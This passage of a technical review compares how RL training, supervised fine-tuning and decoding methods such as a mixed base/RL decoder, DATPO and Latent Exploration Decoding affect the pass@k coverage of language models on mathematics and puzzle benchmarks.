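On graph colouring, most single attempts missed the correct path before RL, and almost every attempt found it afterwards. On leg counting, RL made some questions much easier but left the model unable to solve others. On three other puzzle tasks, including a larger graph-colouring problem, ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model up to the highest number of attempts tested. These three tasks are the study's best examples of new ability, although more samples from the starting model might have closed the gap.

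Other evidence on longer training is mixed. Du and colleagues continued one run for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the grader ignored formatting. In another run, Wu and colleagues found that coverage on AIME 2025 and Minerva rose at intermediate checkpoints but ended below its starting level. Yao and colleagues describe two stages in the opposite order.

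Training on worked examples widens coverage more reliably than RL does. Wu and colleagues compared DAPO, an RL method, with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same dataset. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and fine-tuning scored 36.0%, but with 256 attempts fine-tuning scored 66.9% and DAPO 55.2%. Fine-tuning matched or raised the base model's coverage on all six tests, while DAPO lowered it on four. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored above its base model at every number of attempts. Imitation can teach steps that the base model would hardly ever sample, whereas RL can reinforce those steps only if the model samples them.

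### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Coverage curves show how often two models succeed, but not where their reasoning paths diverge. To examine this, Zhang and colleagues let an RL-trained model intervene while its base model was writing. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training data.

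The mixed decoder runs the base model and the RL-trained model on the same text. At each position, if the two models' most probable next tokens differ, it writes the RL-trained model's choice; otherwise, it samples from the base model at temperature 0.6. The RL-trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
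| "Alright", then the base model's top token wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Mixed decoder | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The mixed decoder recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

The first token is the most visible one that the mixed decoder borrows from the RL-trained model. The RL-trained model usually begins "Alright, I have this problem", and every response from the mixed decoder began with "Alright". Forcing only that word recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing "I" after it as well gave 11.6%, no better than "Alright" alone. Like the low-ranked openings in CoT-decoding, "Alright" probably leads into a style of working that the base model can produce but seldom starts by itself.

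The later tokens mattered more, adding another 5.2 points with the same opening. Using the base model's own top token at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the RL-trained model's particular choices and not from avoiding random sampling there.

Few of these choices look important. Zhang and colleagues studied 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Pause and reflection words such as "Wait" made up less than 3%, though some came at useful moments. In one response, the borrowed "Wait" after a sum led to a check for double-counting.

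Inserting such words by rule hurt accuracy. A rule that inserted "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section after a formula lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. Inserting it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens gave a pass@1 of 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. A pause helps when there is something to check, but it can disrupt reasoning that was going well.

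The base model's entropy indicates fairly well where training made a difference. A position from the 10% that training changed most has higher entropy than a position from the rest about 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hard part is choosing the right token at those positions.

### Coverage of the mixed decoder

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues drew 512 samples per problem from each model and 256 from the mixed decoder.

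| Attempts | Base model | RL-trained model | Mixed decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the RL-trained model between 128 and 256 attempts, consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings. The mixed decoder ended about seven problems ahead of both. Its lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant (interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model is not (−0.3 to 10.7). Results were similar for the larger Qwen3-8B at 256 attempts, where the base model scored 68.3%, the RL-trained model 66.8% and the mixed decoder 72.5%.

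Choosing one model for each whole response, with the RL-trained model used for 92% of responses and the base model for the rest, matched the mixed decoder's pass@1 but covered only 61.5% of problems at 256 attempts. The mixed decoder produced 9.7 different openings per 16 responses, against 3.2 for the RL-trained model, because the base model still wrote most of the text. RL's better choices can therefore be at least partly separated from its loss of variety.

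Guessing could account for some of the lead, because Zhang and colleagues graded only the final answers. On an AIME problem, 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time. The base model and the mixed decoder give more varied answers than the RL-trained model, so they have more chances to be right by accident.

The base model can carry out most of a correct solution once something steers it at certain points. It wrote 96% of the tokens, including most of the calculations. In many of its failures on these problems, it followed a wrong reasoning path even though it could do the steps of a correct one.

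The experiment can't show that the base model would find those paths alone. The mixed decoder's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4% taken from the trained model is about 250 tokens per response. At each of those positions the base model ranked another token higher, so it gave the trained model's token a probability below 50%. The chance that it would sample all 250 tokens itself is less than 1 in 10^75. It doesn't need those exact tokens to solve the problem, but together they carry much of what the trained model learned. Each one also changes what the base model writes next, and the mixed responses were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

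The experiment also doesn't show whether RL created the ability to choose well at those points or strengthened a weak preference that was already there. The decoder still requires the trained model, and it uses more compute than running that model alone because it runs both models for every token.

### Keeping more correct paths within reach

If ordinary RL keeps sampling paths that are already common, one remedy is to search more widely during training. Yu and colleagues first tested how the number of training samples per problem affects coverage, training separately on easy, medium and hard problems. Raising the number from 4 to 16 increased coverage at 256 attempts when training on hard problems and reduced it when training on easy ones. Extra samples on an easy problem mostly reinforce a solution that the model already prefers.

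Their training method, DATPO, therefore samples more paths for problems that the model fails more often. It first samples several complete paths, then branches from the sentences with the highest average entropy. Both the number of branching points per path and the number of branches at each point grow with the failure rate. If both numbers are capped at four, a problem gets 40 paths in all when three of four initial paths fail, and 8 when only one fails. The method also gives a bonus to branches that differ in meaning from their neighbours, but only if they raise the chance of a right answer.

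The table shows averages over five mathematics tests. Coverage is measured over 8 attempts on MATH-500 and 64 on the other tests. TreeRL and AttnRL are earlier methods that also train on trees.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-3B, one attempt | Qwen2.5-3B, coverage | Qwen3-4B, one attempt | Qwen3-4B, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.6% | 37.3% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 48.2% | 30.1% | 58.3% |
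| TreeRL | 21.7% | 46.1% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| AttnRL | 21.3% | 53.0% | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DATPO | 22.4% | 54.9% | 31.3% | 60.4% |

DATPO had the highest average coverage for both models. TreeRL covered fewer problems than GRPO, so using a tree did not by itself improve coverage. With at most 64 attempts, even GRPO was still well ahead of the base model. In other studies, the base model often overtook the trained model only after more attempts, so these results do not show whether DATPO prevents this.

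Yao and colleagues propose learning only from answers that score below the group's average. This avoids rewarding every step of a successful path, including mistakes that the model later corrected. They report that the method preserves most of the base model's diversity and achieves accuracy competitive with GRPO. In the three-token example, though, the change would make no difference on average. Lowering C's score raises A's and B's in the same six-to-one ratio as full training does, so B still ends up at about 3%.

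Decoding can also recover some variety after training, but Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues found in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (ICML 2026) that higher temperatures no longer help some recent reasoning models. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.6 increased coverage for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B but reduced it for the version with further RL for reasoning. In that version, the top token typically has over 90% of the probability, and the top two together have over 99%.

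A language model computes its predictions through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one determines the next token. Tan and colleagues found that intermediate layers are less certain. Their method, Latent Exploration Decoding (LED), uses them as follows:

1. It takes the most probable tokens from the last layer and discards the rest.
2. It reads off the probabilities that earlier layers give to the same tokens.
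3. It adds these probabilities up, working backwards from the last layer, and keeps the combination with the highest entropy.
4. It samples from that combination when the last layer is unsure, and from the last layer as usual when it is confident.

LED does this only while the model is reasoning, not while it writes the final response. On one AIME 2025 problem, the last layer strongly favoured "actually", after which the model listed cases until it reached its length limit. When LED chose "wait" instead, the model re-examined the problem and solved it.

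LED's average gains are small. Across five models and six tests, it raised pass@1 by 0.61 points and coverage with 16 attempts by 1.03 points. For the three models with detailed results, coverage on AIME 2024 did not change. Qwen3-30B's largest coverage gain, from 86.4% to 91.9%, was on GPQA Diamond, where more varied guesses alone can raise the score.

LED may be more useful during training, when a newly found path can still change the model. Tan and colleagues used it to generate the training attempts for GRPO. The trained model reached 43.1% accuracy with ordinary decoding, compared with 42.0% after standard training and 31.3% before training. Using LED in both training and testing raised accuracy to 45.4%.
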